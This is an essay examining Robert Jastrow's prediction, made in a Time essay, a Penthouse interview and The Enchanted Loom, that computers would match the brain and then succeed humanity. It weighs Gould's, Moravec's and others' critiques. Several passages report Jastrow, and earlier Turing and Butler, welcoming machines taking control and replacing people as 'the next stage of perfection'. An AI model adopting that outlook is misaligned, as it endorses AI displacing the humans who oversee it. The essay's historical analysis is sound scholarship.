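# Robert Jastrow's prediction that silicon intelligence will succeed humanity

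## Who Robert Jastrow was and what he predicted

Robert Jastrow (1925–2008) was an American physicist and astronomer who founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and wrote several best-selling books about science. In *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) and two magazine pieces from 1978, he predicted that computers would soon match the human brain, work in partnership with people for a while, and eventually replace them as the most intelligent life on Earth. He regarded computers as a new form of life, based on silicon instead of the carbon compounds that make up plants and animals. He called the more intelligent being that he expected to follow humans their "successor". Jastrow looked forward to this change, which he saw as the next step in a history that had already led from single cells through fishes and reptiles to people.

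### Career

Jastrow trained as a nuclear physicist and received his doctorate from Columbia University in 1948. Two years later, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he explained why colliding protons and neutrons sometimes rebounded as if they had struck something hard. He proposed that a repulsive force of very short range lies inside the attractive force that holds the nucleus together. The combined force is still named after him, according to *Robert Jastrow*, Arking's (2008) obituary in *Physics Today*.

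Jastrow came to space research through the Naval Research Laboratory, where he calculated how the atmosphere slows satellites and brings them down. When the first Sputnik fell out of orbit, the Soviet government accused the United States of keeping pieces that had landed in Alaska. Jastrow went to a meeting in Moscow and used the last radar sightings to show that the satellite had come down over Asia. NASA recruited him in October 1958, the month it opened, to run its theoretical division. In 1961 he persuaded the agency to let him move the division to New York, next to Columbia, where he set up the Goddard Institute and directed it until 1981. According to NASA's *Dr. Robert Jastrow, 1925-2008* (2008), he kept the permanent staff small and relied on students, postdoctoral researchers and university faculty for much of the work.

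He also thought scientists owed the public an account of what it had paid for. He appeared on more than a hundred CBS television programmes about space, was a guest on the *Today* and *Tonight* shows, and wrote about a dozen books, beginning with *Red Giants and White Dwarfs* (1967). In later life he turned to policy. The biographical entry *Jastrow, Robert 1925-2008* records that he co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank, in 1984, defended Ronald Reagan's missile-defence plan, and doubted that human activity was causing dangerous warming.

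Neither computing nor evolutionary biology was his field. He used computers every day at the institute, and for the rest he relied on reading.

### *The Enchanted Loom*

Simon & Schuster published *The Enchanted Loom* on 1 November 1981, according to Kirkus Reviews. Later writers sometimes give 1983 or 1984, the years of reprints. Jastrow considered it the third part of a trilogy. *Red Giants and White Dwarfs* covered the stars and the origin of the elements, *Until the Sun Dies* (1977) came next, and *The Enchanted Loom* covered the brain and what might come after it.

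The title comes from Charles Sherrington, the British physiologist who did much to establish how nerve cells work together. In his Gifford Lectures of 1937–38, Sherrington described the brain of a person waking up as a dark surface across which points of light spread until the whole becomes "an enchanted loom", with millions of shuttles weaving a pattern that keeps dissolving. Jastrow took this image of living tissue for a book in which he treats the brain as a very compact set of circuits, a view that easily leads to the question of whether somebody could build the circuits out of another material.

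The book is 183 pages long, and most of it is natural history. The first two of its twelve chapters cover the origin of life and the beginnings of intelligence. The next two cover the early mammals, which relied on smell in the dark, and the later ones that moved into daylight and needed brain circuits for vision. The fifth, "Brains and Computers", is the first to compare the two, and the next four return to the brain's wiring and the last steps of human evolution. The final three are "Our Brain's Successor", "The Thinking Computer" and "An End and a Beginning". The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1982, said the part on computers took up less than thirty pages. He found that part provocative and possibly right in outline, but thought the long account of evolution before it was a failure.

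Kirkus had been less enthusiastic. Its reviewer admired Jastrow's ability to condense but complained that he presented many points as settled when specialists still disputed them, and wished for "more facts and less fancy".

### The stages of the prediction

Jastrow set out most of the forecast in a 1978 essay for *Time* magazine, three years before the book. Richard Ballad interviewed him for *Penthouse* the same year. This report quotes the interview from Afflictor's *I Say That Computers, As We Call Them, Are A Newly Emerging*, a blog post that reprinted part of it. Quotations from the book come from passages copied out by Gould, the historian Theodore Roszak, and the compiler of a website of reading notes. The essay, interview and book agree on the general course of events but differ on timing and on how long humans would keep a part in it.

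Jastrow's forecast starts with computers becoming alive. In the *Time* essay, *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, he expected this to happen in "another 15 years or so", or by about 1993. Computers already imitated life, he wrote, and as they grew more complex, the imitation would become harder to distinguish from the original. He expected readers to object that machines have no drives or emotions, and answered that programmers can put in whatever drives are useful, much as nature gave our ancestors drives to help them survive. He cited Arthur Samuel, who had two IBM computers learn checkers by playing each other. They learned slowly until Samuel made them look further ahead whenever they were losing, which Jastrow described as programming in a will to win. They then improved quickly, and one beat Samuel and then a champion who had not lost to a human in eight years.

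Jastrow made a stronger claim to Ballad, that computers were *already* "a newly emerging form of life". He said they responded to stimuli, reasoned and learned from experience. They did not reproduce sexually or die, but he said people built new ones and supplied electricity as their food. Nothing had happened to computers in 1978 to fulfil his fifteen-year forecast, so the difference lies in how loosely he used the word "life". Much existing equipment would have met the few criteria he gave Ballad.

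Both of Jastrow's 1978 texts predicted that computers would reach parity with the brain around 2000. In *Time* he counted computers in generations, from vacuum tubes through transistors to chips, and expected a sixth generation in the 1990s whose compactness and reasoning power would "begin to match" the brain's. In the interview he said the curves of human and computer ability would cross by the end of the century. He based both dates on steady exponential growth in computing power. His idea of parity was fairly modest. The machines of 2000 would resemble someone with a new doctorate, very strong and very narrow, with no human wisdom, and managers would have to supply the intuition. According to Gould's summary of the book, Jastrow tied the same expectation to miniaturisation, because a computer of human capacity would fit into a human-sized space once chips were small and dense enough.

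At that point, Jastrow thought, people and computers would enter a symbiosis, in which each needs the other. He credited the idea to John Kemeny, the mathematician who was then president of Dartmouth College. In the second half of Time's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, he described humans providing electricity and spare parts and continuing to build new computers. The computers would look after society's economic and social needs, which had become too complicated for people to manage alone. By the time of the interview, he was predicting that silicon entities would be "controlling and regulating" the affairs of the twenty-first century. That is a lot of authority to give to something with no human wisdom, and he did not explain in either piece how the human managers would keep their share of it.

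Kemeny had been more careful. *Man and the Computer* (1972), which grew out of a series of lectures, did ask whether the computer might count as a new species. Edgar Canty's 1976 review of the book in Creative Computing listed the traits Kemeny examined: metabolism, locomotion, reproduction, individuality, intelligence and naturalness. But Kemeny also asked whether the new species would be a symbiote or a parasite, and answered that this depended on human foresight. He wanted a federally subsidised agency to develop computer systems for the public. He also had a low opinion of progress in artificial intelligence, writing that the 1960s had shown that teaching computers a higher form of intelligence was vastly harder than some of its proponents had guessed.

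Kemeny predicted that by 1990 every home would have a computer, priced like a black-and-white television and connected to a national network that would need only nine large machines. In *Man and the Computer*, a review for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, Turner (1973) found the case convincing because it required "no radical assumptions about computers". Jastrow kept Kemeny's idea of a symbiosis between humans and computers, but his own prediction did rely on radical assumptions.

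Before Kemeny's book, Licklider (1960) had borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, using the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it as the model. The larva lives and feeds in the fig's ovary, so the insect would starve without the tree, which in turn cannot reproduce without the insect. The example doesn't suggest that either partner will eventually outgrow the other.

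After describing a partnership between humans and computers in *Time*, Jastrow wrote that it "will not last very long." He reasoned that computer intelligence was growing with no natural limit in sight, while the human brain had stayed the same size for 100,000 years and had room for only so much wiring. He therefore expected a new species to arise out of humanity, as *Homo sapiens* had followed *Homo erectus*, and thought it "more likely to be made of silicon" than of flesh.

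Jastrow never settled on a date for this last stage, the succession, though his dates in the 1990s are definite enough to check. A few lines after saying that the partnership would be brief, he wrote that the history of life suggested the new species would take about a million years to evolve. Perhaps he meant "not very long" as an astronomer would, compared with the billions of years he went on to discuss. But a million years is the pace of biological evolution, and he expected a silicon species because computers improve so much faster than that. In the interview, he himself raised the question of what would happen in the thirtieth or fortieth century, and answered it by pointing to the six billion years left to the sun.

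He was also less sure in the interview that the partnership had to end. Asked whether humans would die out like the dodo, he replied that biological and silicon intelligence might live in symbiosis, with people continuing to serve the silicon brain while it served them. Ballad then asked whether the computer beings would triumph in the end, and he said yes. He meant that they would triumph without a war, as mammals had over dinosaurs, and he called the result "the next stage of perfection". He imagined that the new beings would have no human emotions but would be curious about the universe and capable of aesthetic perceptions far beyond ours.

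Jastrow describes the successor in more than one way in the book. One sentence that Gould quoted is close to the *Time* essay: "mankind is destined to have a still more intelligent successor". In a passage on the reading-notes site, however, the successor would contain a human brain. Jastrow had described how mammals kept the reptile's centres for hunger, sex and flight and added new structures around them, until the human cortex enclosed them all. By the same process, he wrote, a "still newer and greater brain" would join the cortex and work together with it. Near the end of the book, he also described a scientist transferring the contents of his own mind into a computer. Roszak (2000) quotes that passage in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, including Jastrow's description of silicon life as "the mature form of intelligent life in the universe".

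Jastrow reasoned that most planets are billions of years older than Earth, so any life on them must have gone through the same transition long ago. He said in *Time* that television signals from Earth had already passed about fifty stars like the sun. He expected proof within 15 or 20 years, in the form of a reply, possibly from something like R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*. No reply came between 1993 and 1998, the period he had predicted. He returned to the idea in the book, in which, Kirkus reported, human and machine brains unite and then look together for older civilisations that have already made the same union.

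### Earlier predictions

Much of this was familiar by 1978. The English novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that by building machines we were "creating our own successors" and would over the ages become the inferior race. In the early 1950s the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and eventually take control. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He thought someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted in Vinge 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*).

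Good's mechanism does not appear in Jastrow's *Time* essay, where people still build each new generation of computers and the improvement comes from better components. Gould remarked that others had already made the book's case about computers, though less eloquently. Jastrow added the fossil record to that case. Butler had applied the language of evolution to machines, but Jastrow spent most of a book arguing that three billion years of life on Earth pointed towards them.

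## Does the history of life point to a more intelligent successor?

Jastrow argued that intelligence had risen throughout the history of life and that the human brain had stopped growing. He still expected intelligence to keep rising, so he predicted that something more intelligent than humans would appear, probably made of silicon.

Jastrow relied on fossils as evidence that intelligence had risen, writing in *The Enchanted Loom* of a "seemingly inexorable trend toward greater intelligence in the higher animals". The trend premise is the claim that this rise has been steady and will continue beyond humans. In *Time*, he called human evolution "a nearly finished chapter", conceding only that the brain's organisation might have improved while its size stayed the same. He wrote that only a "carbon-chemistry chauvinist" would assume that the next species must be our flesh-and-blood descendants.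 In the interview that Afflictor reprinted, he said he preferred silicon because it resists damage, is "essentially immortal", and allows a brain of any size.

Jastrow's argument has a problem even without objections from biologists. If the human brain stopped growing 100,000 years ago, the trend has already stopped in the lineage he cared about most. He could expect it to resume in silicon only if it was a general feature of life, not just something that happened to our ancestors.

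### Is there a trend?

Stephen Jay Gould thought the history of life showed no general trend toward greater intelligence. Reviewing Jastrow's book in The New York Review of Books, he compared its scheme to the chain of being, the old idea that all creatures stand on a single ladder. Palaeontologists had known for more than a century that the ladder fitted the fossils badly. Gould described life as a bush with millions of branches. Most multicellular creatures are insects, which have done very well without becoming more intelligent, and each person's gut holds more *E. coli* bacteria than there are people on Earth. He quoted Darwin, who was convinced that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists".

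For about five-sixths of life's history, almost all living things were single cells. The bacteria and blue-green algae among them looked much the same at the end of those three billion years as at the beginning. Jastrow called this period "some three billion years of invisible progress". He was partly right, because cells with nuclei appeared during it, a transition Gould himself later called vitally important, but this was not progress in intelligence.

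Gould was harsher about Jastrow's account of the primates. Jastrow had written that the monkey hardly changed in 30 million years ("His story was complete") while the ape went on evolving. Gould asked which monkey he meant. There are more than a hundred species of monkey, from tiny marmosets to baboons, and they are the most widespread and successful primates. Only about five species of ape remain, plus "one peculiarly capable descendant", humans. The small talapoin monkey has a larger brain relative to its body weight than any ape. Gould also corrected Jastrow's claim that the first australopithecines, early relatives of humans, had brains twice as large as an ape's. Their brains were not twice as large after adjusting for body size.

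The two men also disagreed about body size. Jastrow explained that animals in any lineage tend to grow larger until food runs short, because the largest in each generation are the safest from attack and leave the most offspring. Biologists call this tendency Cope's rule. Gould replied that it is common but far from inevitable, and that it had no accepted explanation. In the most careful study he knew, of clams from the age of the dinosaurs, one-sixth of lineages grew larger, five-sixths stayed the same and none shrank. He did not name the study, but it was probably Anthony Hallam's work on Jurassic bivalves. In *How rare is phyletic gradualism and what is its evolutionary significance*, Hallam reported gradual growth in "at least a significant minority of species".

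Gould added that random change could produce the observed increases in size if the first members of a group were small, because there is more room to become larger than smaller. Later evidence from marine animals goes against him. *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015) covers 17,208 genera over 542 million years. Average body volume rose 150-fold and the maximum more than 100,000-fold, which is more than random drift from a small start can explain. The data do not support Jastrow's explanation either. Most of the increase came from some classes of animals diversifying more than others, rather than from steady selection for larger bodies within populations. A whole group can therefore show a real trend even though most of its lineages are not getting larger.

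Gould suspected that Jastrow had a religious reason for seeing evolution as a ladder. Jastrow had asked whether "this history of events leading to man, with its clear direction," could "yet be undirected". Gould answered that the direction was in Jastrow's mind. He also said Jastrow misunderstood Darwin when he asked whether humans could have arisen "by chance alone". Chance supplies the mutations, but natural selection keeps the useful ones. Monkeys typing at random would eventually produce the *Aeneid* if they could keep each correct letter.

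According to Kirkus's review of *The Enchanted Loom*, Jastrow declared himself an agnostic and attributed the upward progress to slow Darwinian selection. His motive matters less than Gould made it seem, because he could have hoped to find God in the fossils and still been right about them. The monkeys and bacteria are better evidence than his motive that he was wrong.

### Following only the most intelligent lineage

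Jastrow could have replied that bacteria are irrelevant because he was predicting what the most intelligent thing on Earth would be, and a single lineage could produce it. Gould anticipated this reply, saying that we have a personal interest in the path that led to us, but that the paths to aardvarks, anchovies and artichokes are just as long. Even our own path was a series of accidents separated by long periods of stability. He asked whether, if primates had died out with the dinosaurs, horses would now be praising good legs as the universal measure of advance.

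The astronomer Charles Lineweaver later identified the statistical mistake. His *Paleontological Tests* (2007) examines a well-known chart of brain size over the past 200 million years, based on the palaeoneurologist Harry Jerison's skull measurements. The chart uses the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain weight with what would be expected for its body weight, and the quotient rises along the line leading to humans. Lineweaver pointed out that this rise was almost inevitable, because humans have the highest quotient of any living animal and so their ancestors must have had lower ones. He drew the same chart for noses, with elephants at the top, and found the same rise, but this doesn't show that life tends towards longer noses. Most of the groups on Jerison's chart kept roughly the same quotient after they branched off from the human line.

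The highest level of intelligence on Earth has still risen, whichever lineage held the record. In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), Gould explained how this could happen without any drive towards intelligence. Life began about as simple as it could be, at a lower limit he called the "left wall". Descendants of the first cells could not become much simpler, but they could become more complex, and a few did. If lineages wander in both directions, the maximum complexity will tend to rise over time, while the most common kind of life will still be bacteria. Two early studies looked at groups that had begun far enough from the wall to move either way. Daniel McShea examined the vertebrae of mammals and George Boyajian the shell patterns of ammonites, and neither found a tendency towards greater complexity.

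Random spread would still give Jastrow some support, since one might expect it to produce a new record for intelligence eventually. But it would give no reason to expect that record soon, or to expect the record-holder to "arise out of man", as he put it in *Time*.

The Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, took nearly the opposite view from Gould and called something very like a human "an evolutionary inevitability". His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same solution. Octopuses and humans both have camera eyes, though their last common ancestor, which lived some 550 million years ago, lacked one. He thinks intelligence is convergent too. *Map of life predicts ET so where is he*, a University of Cambridge article on his book *The Runes of Evolution*, gives the playfulness of octopuses and some birds as an example.

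Conway Morris also responded to a famous experiment in which twelve populations of *E. coli* evolved separately in a laboratory. After more than 30,000 generations, one of them evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which the experimenters attributed to a lucky sequence of mutations. Conway Morris accepted that luck was involved but noted that most other microbes can already use citrate.

The two palaeontologists disagree most clearly about the triumph of mammals over dinosaurs, the event Jastrow chose as his model for the succession. Gould observed that mammals had been insignificant for 100 million years until an asteroid removed the competition. "Mass extinctions only postpone," Conway Morris replied in *Life*, an article for Times Higher Education, "they cannot cancel." He argued that an ice age would have brought mammals to dominance anyway, because warm-blooded mammals and birds would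 have taken over the cold regions and then moved into the tropics.

Three other groups on Jerison's chart do support Conway Morris. Dolphins, birds, and the hoofed and carnivorous mammals all developed larger relative brains after separating from our line. Lineweaver replied that such similar results are unsurprising, because the common ancestor of dolphins and humans already had a head, a small brain and a long-established set of genes for adjusting it. He added that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years and have not built a radio telescope. The blog post *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011) argues that complex intelligence like ours evolved once, as feathers did, and that those who call it inevitable do so out of faith.

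Biologists have not settled this debate. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a paper on fishes in extreme environments, treats both chance and repetition as well established, and predicting when evolution will repeat itself as the open problem. But even if Conway Morris were entirely right, that would not be enough to support Jastrow's prediction. Convergence means that lineages keep arriving at the same few workable designs. If the human mind is one of them, we have reason to expect more minds like ours, but no evidence about whether a better design is possible.

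### From brains to machines

Gould also made an objection that would apply even if the trend were real. "Computers do not breed," he wrote. Biological evolution works through descent, with small copying errors and natural selection among the results. Engineers do not improve computers that way, so any direction that selection gave to animal evolution is no guide to how computers will develop. Jastrow himself had said that people reproduce computers. He regarded this as a detail of how the new life form worked, but it removes the mechanism that was supposed to continue the trend.

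His timescales show the problem. In the *Time* essay, Jastrow based his forecast of parity in the 1990s on the tenfold growth in computing power every eight years since 1946. At that rate, the million years he allowed for the new species would contain 125,000 tenfold increases.

Jastrow's figures may be compatible, since matching the brain's reasoning power is less than becoming a new species, and he may have expected the rest to take longer. He also used the million years to show that the transition would be short compared with the age of other planets, and a generous upper limit was enough for that. But he could not use both rates for the same forecast. At the pace of the fossil record, the successor is far too distant for the computers of the 1990s to matter, and a forecast based on the progress of chips gets no support from three billion years of natural history.

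Jastrow did offer a more direct link between the two, based on the structure of the brain. In extracts on the reading-notes page for *The Enchanted Loom*, he described two mentalities in one body: an "old brain" of instincts inherited from reptiles and early mammals, and the cerebral cortex, which reasons and usually keeps the old brain under control. His forecast that a still newer brain would join the cortex followed this pattern.

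Kirkus's reviewer found this old-fashioned in 1981 and likened it to the nineteenth-century psychology that set a superior reasoning faculty against a lurking beast. Scientists who compare brains across species have since largely abandoned the idea that evolution added new layers on top of an old brain. Fishes and reptiles also have a forebrain, with tissue corresponding to the region that forms the cortex in mammals. The supposedly ancient parts have also kept evolving. Evolution enlarged and rewired parts that vertebrates already shared.

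Jastrow's own account shows some of this. He wrote that the cerebral hemispheres began as two swellings in the part of the brain that handled smell, a part fishes already had, and that they swelled further when mammals needed circuits for vision. The hemispheres therefore grew from an existing part of the brain, whereas people would have to build a silicon brain outside it and connect the two. They may do that one day, but the history of the cortex is no reason to expect it.

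Gould rejected the argument but not the idea of a successor. He called silicon chips "the agents of our future irrelevance", but he preferred to see the change as a real break in the Earth's history. He borrowed an idea from the historian Bruce Mazlish, who had suggested in 1967 that computers would end the belief that our mental power is unique, a blow to human pride like those from Copernicus, Darwin and Freud.

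A break would also leave open what kind of mind comes next. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who suggests that the most important thinking machines will have thoughts that we cannot, and need not think faster or more deeply than we do. Such machines would not fit on Jastrow's ladder of increasing intelligence.

### Older planets and the missing reply

Jastrow's remaining argument was the astronomical one, that life on older planets must already have passed through our stage. If life is common, he wrote in *Time*, its most intelligent forms must be as far beyond us as we are beyond a worm, which he gave as the highest form of life a billion years ago. (By Gould's dates there were no animals at all then, which would make the gap even wider.)

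This assumes the trend premise, so it cannot independently support it. Old planets have old life only if life starts easily, and old life is highly intelligent only if life generally moves in that direction. Frank Drake, who made the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1960, reasoned similarly. When Lineweaver asked him for his best evidence that others had built radio telescopes, Drake pointed to the steady increase in brain size in Earth's fossils. The biologist Ernst Mayr had objected to a similar argument from Carl Sagan on the grounds that intelligence had evolved in only one of more than 28 major groups of animals, or perhaps two if one counts the octopus and its relatives.

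The opposite assumption, that human-like intelligence is unique in evolutionary history, is not secure either. The "hard-steps" model makes this assumption, but *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions it, partly because crows and various mammals also use tools. If our intelligence differs from theirs only in degree, intelligence like ours may be less rare elsewhere than Mayr believed.

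Jastrow's argument did at least give him a testable prediction, that our television broadcasts would receive a reply, but none has come and his deadline is well past. In his 2006–07 lecture *Meeting the Aliens*, Conway Morris said the search had "drawn a complete blank". He still found this baffling in *The Runes of Evolution* (2015), where he wrote, "We should not be alone, but we are."

The failed prediction is stronger evidence against Jastrow's confidence than against intelligent life in general. *I Love Lucy*, one of the programmes he mentioned, first aired in 1951. The signal had to travel out and the reply had to travel back by 1998, so a reply could only have come from within about 23 light-years. At most a few dozen of the galaxy's roughly 300 billion stars are both that close and similar to the sun. To expect an answer from so few, Jastrow had to believe that almost any suitable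 star would have someone listening.

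## Would computers match the human brain?

Jastrow's predictions for the 1990s relied on the hardware premise, the claim that a computer with enough small, densely connected parts can match the human brain. They did not depend on fossil evidence, because engineers might still build such a machine even if life has no general tendency towards intelligence.

### More circuits in less space

Jastrow explained the growth of animal brains in the same way. Once mammals relied on vision, he wrote in *The Enchanted Loom*, "more circuits had to be added". In this view, a human brain outperforms a monkey's because it has more neurons and connections, and a computer with as many parts could match it.

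According to Gould's summary in *The New York Review of Books*, Jastrow thought only size had kept computers from matching the human brain. The first computers used vacuum tubes, and a vacuum-tube machine able to match even an australopithecine's brain would have been several times larger than New York. Silicon chips removed this obstacle. Jastrow also thought computers could avoid one of the brain's weaknesses. In *Time*, he described a "wiring defect" that stops people from absorbing several streams of information at once and acting on them quickly, and said this was because the brain had evolved when life was slower.

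Gould rejected the trend premise but was willing to consider this one. People often object that a bigger computer only has more circuitry, and that no amount of circuitry can produce thought. Gould allowed that this might be true, but he also found it "not inconceivable" that wit, wisdom and insight require only a vast increase in the number and connectivity of circuits. He pointed out that adding more of something can change what kind of thing it is. For example, water at 50 degrees Celsius is not half boiling, and doubling a computer's size may do more than let it keep accounts twice as fast.

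This is a fair answer to the objection, but it makes Jastrow's dates harder to defend. If intelligence appears suddenly at some threshold, a curve of computing power can be used to predict the date only if the threshold is known. Gould mentioned connectivity as well as number. Two machines with the same number of parts can behave very differently depending on how the parts are connected and what program they run.

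### How far behind were computers in 1978?

Jastrow wrote in *Time* that computing power had increased tenfold every eight years since 1946, but in the interview that Afflictor reprinted, he said tenfold every seven years since 1950. Both rates give a ten-thousandfold increase by 1978. Over the next 15 years, however, computing power would multiply by about 75 at the first rate and about 139 at the second.

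Computers could match the brain by 1993 only if those of 1978 were at most 75 to 139 times less powerful than the brain. For a match by 2000, they could be up to about 560 to 1,390 times less powerful.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, thought the gap was far wider. Moravec (1978) calculated in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* that a typical computer was a millionth as powerful as a human brain. His example was the PDP-10, a common machine in AI laboratories, which carried out about a million instructions a second.

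Moravec got this figure in two ways, and gave the details in a longer essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978). One calculation started from the retina, which performs simple operations on an image, such as detecting edges. He assumed that the brain's visual areas do similar work in about a thousand successive layers. At ten images a second, that makes 10,000 operations on a million-point image every second. A PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. The visual areas make up about a tenth of the brain, so matching the whole brain would take a computer a million times faster than the PDP-10.

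In his other calculation, Moravec treated neurons as simple on-off switches. Forty billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, can generate 40 trillion bits of information a second. The PDP-10 could generate about ten million. The ratio is four million, which Moravec described as about a million. He admitted that his assumptions were open to challenge, including his choice to ignore any chemical storage of information.

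The largest scientific computers, which cost about ten million dollars, were 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, so they were about 10,000 times weaker than the brain. Moravec also assumed faster growth than Jastrow did, with the cost of computing falling tenfold every five years. The table applies all three rates to both of Moravec's gaps, starting from 1978.

| Growth rate | Gain by 1993 | Gain by 2000 | Largest computers match the brain | Typical computers match the brain |
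|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every eight years (Jastrow, *Time*) | 75 | 560 | 2010 | 2026 |
| Tenfold every seven years (Jastrow, *Penthouse*) | 139 | 1,390 | 2006 | 2020 |
| Tenfold every five years (Moravec) | 1,000 | 25,000 | 1998 | 2008 |

Moravec and Jastrow both expected machines with the brain's power by about 2000, but Jastrow's growth rates were too slow to close Moravec's gap by then.

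Computers improved faster than Jastrow expected. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about six million dollars and performed more than ten trillion operations a second. It was roughly 100,000 times as fast as the ten-million-dollar machines of 1978, whereas Jastrow's rates would have given an increase of 1,800 to 5,200 times.

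Jastrow's larger mistake was to underestimate the gap between computers and the brain, as even Moravec had. Moravec first estimated the brain's speed at about a trillion operations a second, then raised this to ten trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, reached the last figure by estimating that the retina performs the equivalent of a billion instructions a second and multiplying by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. Roboticists' workstations in the mid-1990s ran at about 100 million instructions a second. By his new estimate, they were still a million times too slow, the same gap he had calculated for the PDP-10. He now expected a personal computer to match the brain by about 2030.

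If the estimate of ten trillion is closer, the Virginia Tech cluster had the brain's computing power only a few years after Jastrow's date. It filled far more than a human-sized space, and it could not think like a person. The cluster is not quite a fair test of the hardware premise, since roboticists, as Moravec noted, did not have supercomputers like this to work with. But it suggests that computing power alone was not enough to produce human-like thought.

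### Samuel's checkers program

Jastrow's main example of a machine that learned was Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Jastrow described it correctly in outline but got several details wrong and greatly exaggerated its success.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explained that a single program played both sides of the games that Jastrow attributed to two IBM computers. The program judged a position by adding up features such as the number of pieces, each with its own weight. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move. The other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. If Alpha did badly in three games, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring in case it was stuck.

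Jastrow's "will to win" was what Samuel called a sense of direction. When a program has two kings against one, almost any move leads to a win eventually, so it may keep moving without ever winning. Samuel solved this by slightly reducing the score of each outcome for every move needed to reach it. The program then chose the quickest win when it was ahead and the slowest defeat when it was behind. How far ahead it looked depended mainly on whether either side was about to capture a piece. Losing did not make it look further ahead, as Jastrow believed it did.

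Jastrow was right that this mattered, since several of Samuel's early attempts at learning had failed without it. But Samuel set the program's goal. He pointed out that if he reversed the sign of the term for pieces, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose.

The champion in Jastrow's story was Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut who lost a single game to the program in 1962. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an analysis of the game by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. Nealey had not yet won even his state championship. Jastrow's "eight years" probably comes from Nealey's comment that no human had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954, "when I lost my last game". Nealey had a drawn position until he made a beginner's mistake.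 The program then made a mistake that would have let him draw, but he missed the chance.

Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel wrote that the program still could not outplay the best humans. Walter Hellman, the world champion, had won all four games he played against it by mail. Jastrow told his version in 1978, when many people thought computers had mastered checkers. Schaeffer found the same error in *Omni*, *Horizon* and *Science News*.

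The program's real achievement was still impressive. It learned to play better than Samuel, who was not a good player, in eight to ten hours of computer time.

### Programs, methods and data

Samuel's papers also show how much a computer can improve without better hardware. By 1967 he was using alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice because one side would never allow them. He calculated that in ideal conditions the program could look ten moves ahead in about five minutes, while checking every possibility would take more than 1,000 hours. He wrote that in real games the method could easily cut the work by a factor of a thousand or more. At Jastrow's growth rates, hardware would have taken 21 to 24 years to provide the same gain.

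Samuel also found a faster way for the program to learn. He put about 250,000 positions from expert games on magnetic tape and had the program compare its preferred moves with the experts' choices. It could study 300 to 600 moves a minute this way, versus about one when it learned by playing. He tested two ways of scoring positions on the same games. The old one, which added up the features, reached a correlation of 0.26 with the experts' choices and stopped improving. A new one that allowed for combinations of features reached 0.48.

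He could not get the program to invent new features. It could adjust the weights of its features, but it relied on a list made by people. The experts who helped him were among the best players in the world, but they could not put most of what they knew into words. In 1967 he thought a program that found its own features was as far off as it had been in 1959.

AI researchers disagreed about how much hardware mattered. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought the lack of power was delaying those breakthroughs. The program he was writing to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera needed several minutes for each image. Comparing two versions could take hours, and he couldn't try any idea that would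 make the program ten times slower. He compared AI to early aviation, in which inventors struggled until engines became powerful enough for their weight. But even Moravec wrote that a sufficiently powerful computer would also need the right programs, and that nobody agreed on how long those would take. Jastrow's growth curves didn't include that time.

The history of neural networks supports both sides. These are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Samuel considered this approach in 1959 but thought practical results were a long way off, because the networks people could build were so much smaller than an animal's. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and they do require enormous computing power, but they also needed data to learn from. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and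 beyond* looks back at a 1989 article that credited the revival of neural networks to cheap memory, faster computers and better learning rules. The data was still missing, and the internet began to supply it only in the late 1990s, so a computer as powerful as the brain would have had little to learn from in 1993.

### What came true

Computers did not match the brain in the 1990s. They became very good at a few tasks, much like the "idiot savant machines" that Moravec had expected to come before human equivalence.

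Jastrow's description of machines with the strength and narrowness of a new Ph.D. fits the machines of 2026 better than those of 2000. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research requires, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. On its original chart, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The updated chart adds much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

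These models can answer questions on far more subjects than any one graduate, so they are not narrow in the way Jastrow meant. They are strongest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, which also makes those subjects well suited to training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links a recent speed-up in progress to the reasoning models that first appeared in 2024. The timing suggests that a new training method contributed, as well as better chips. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

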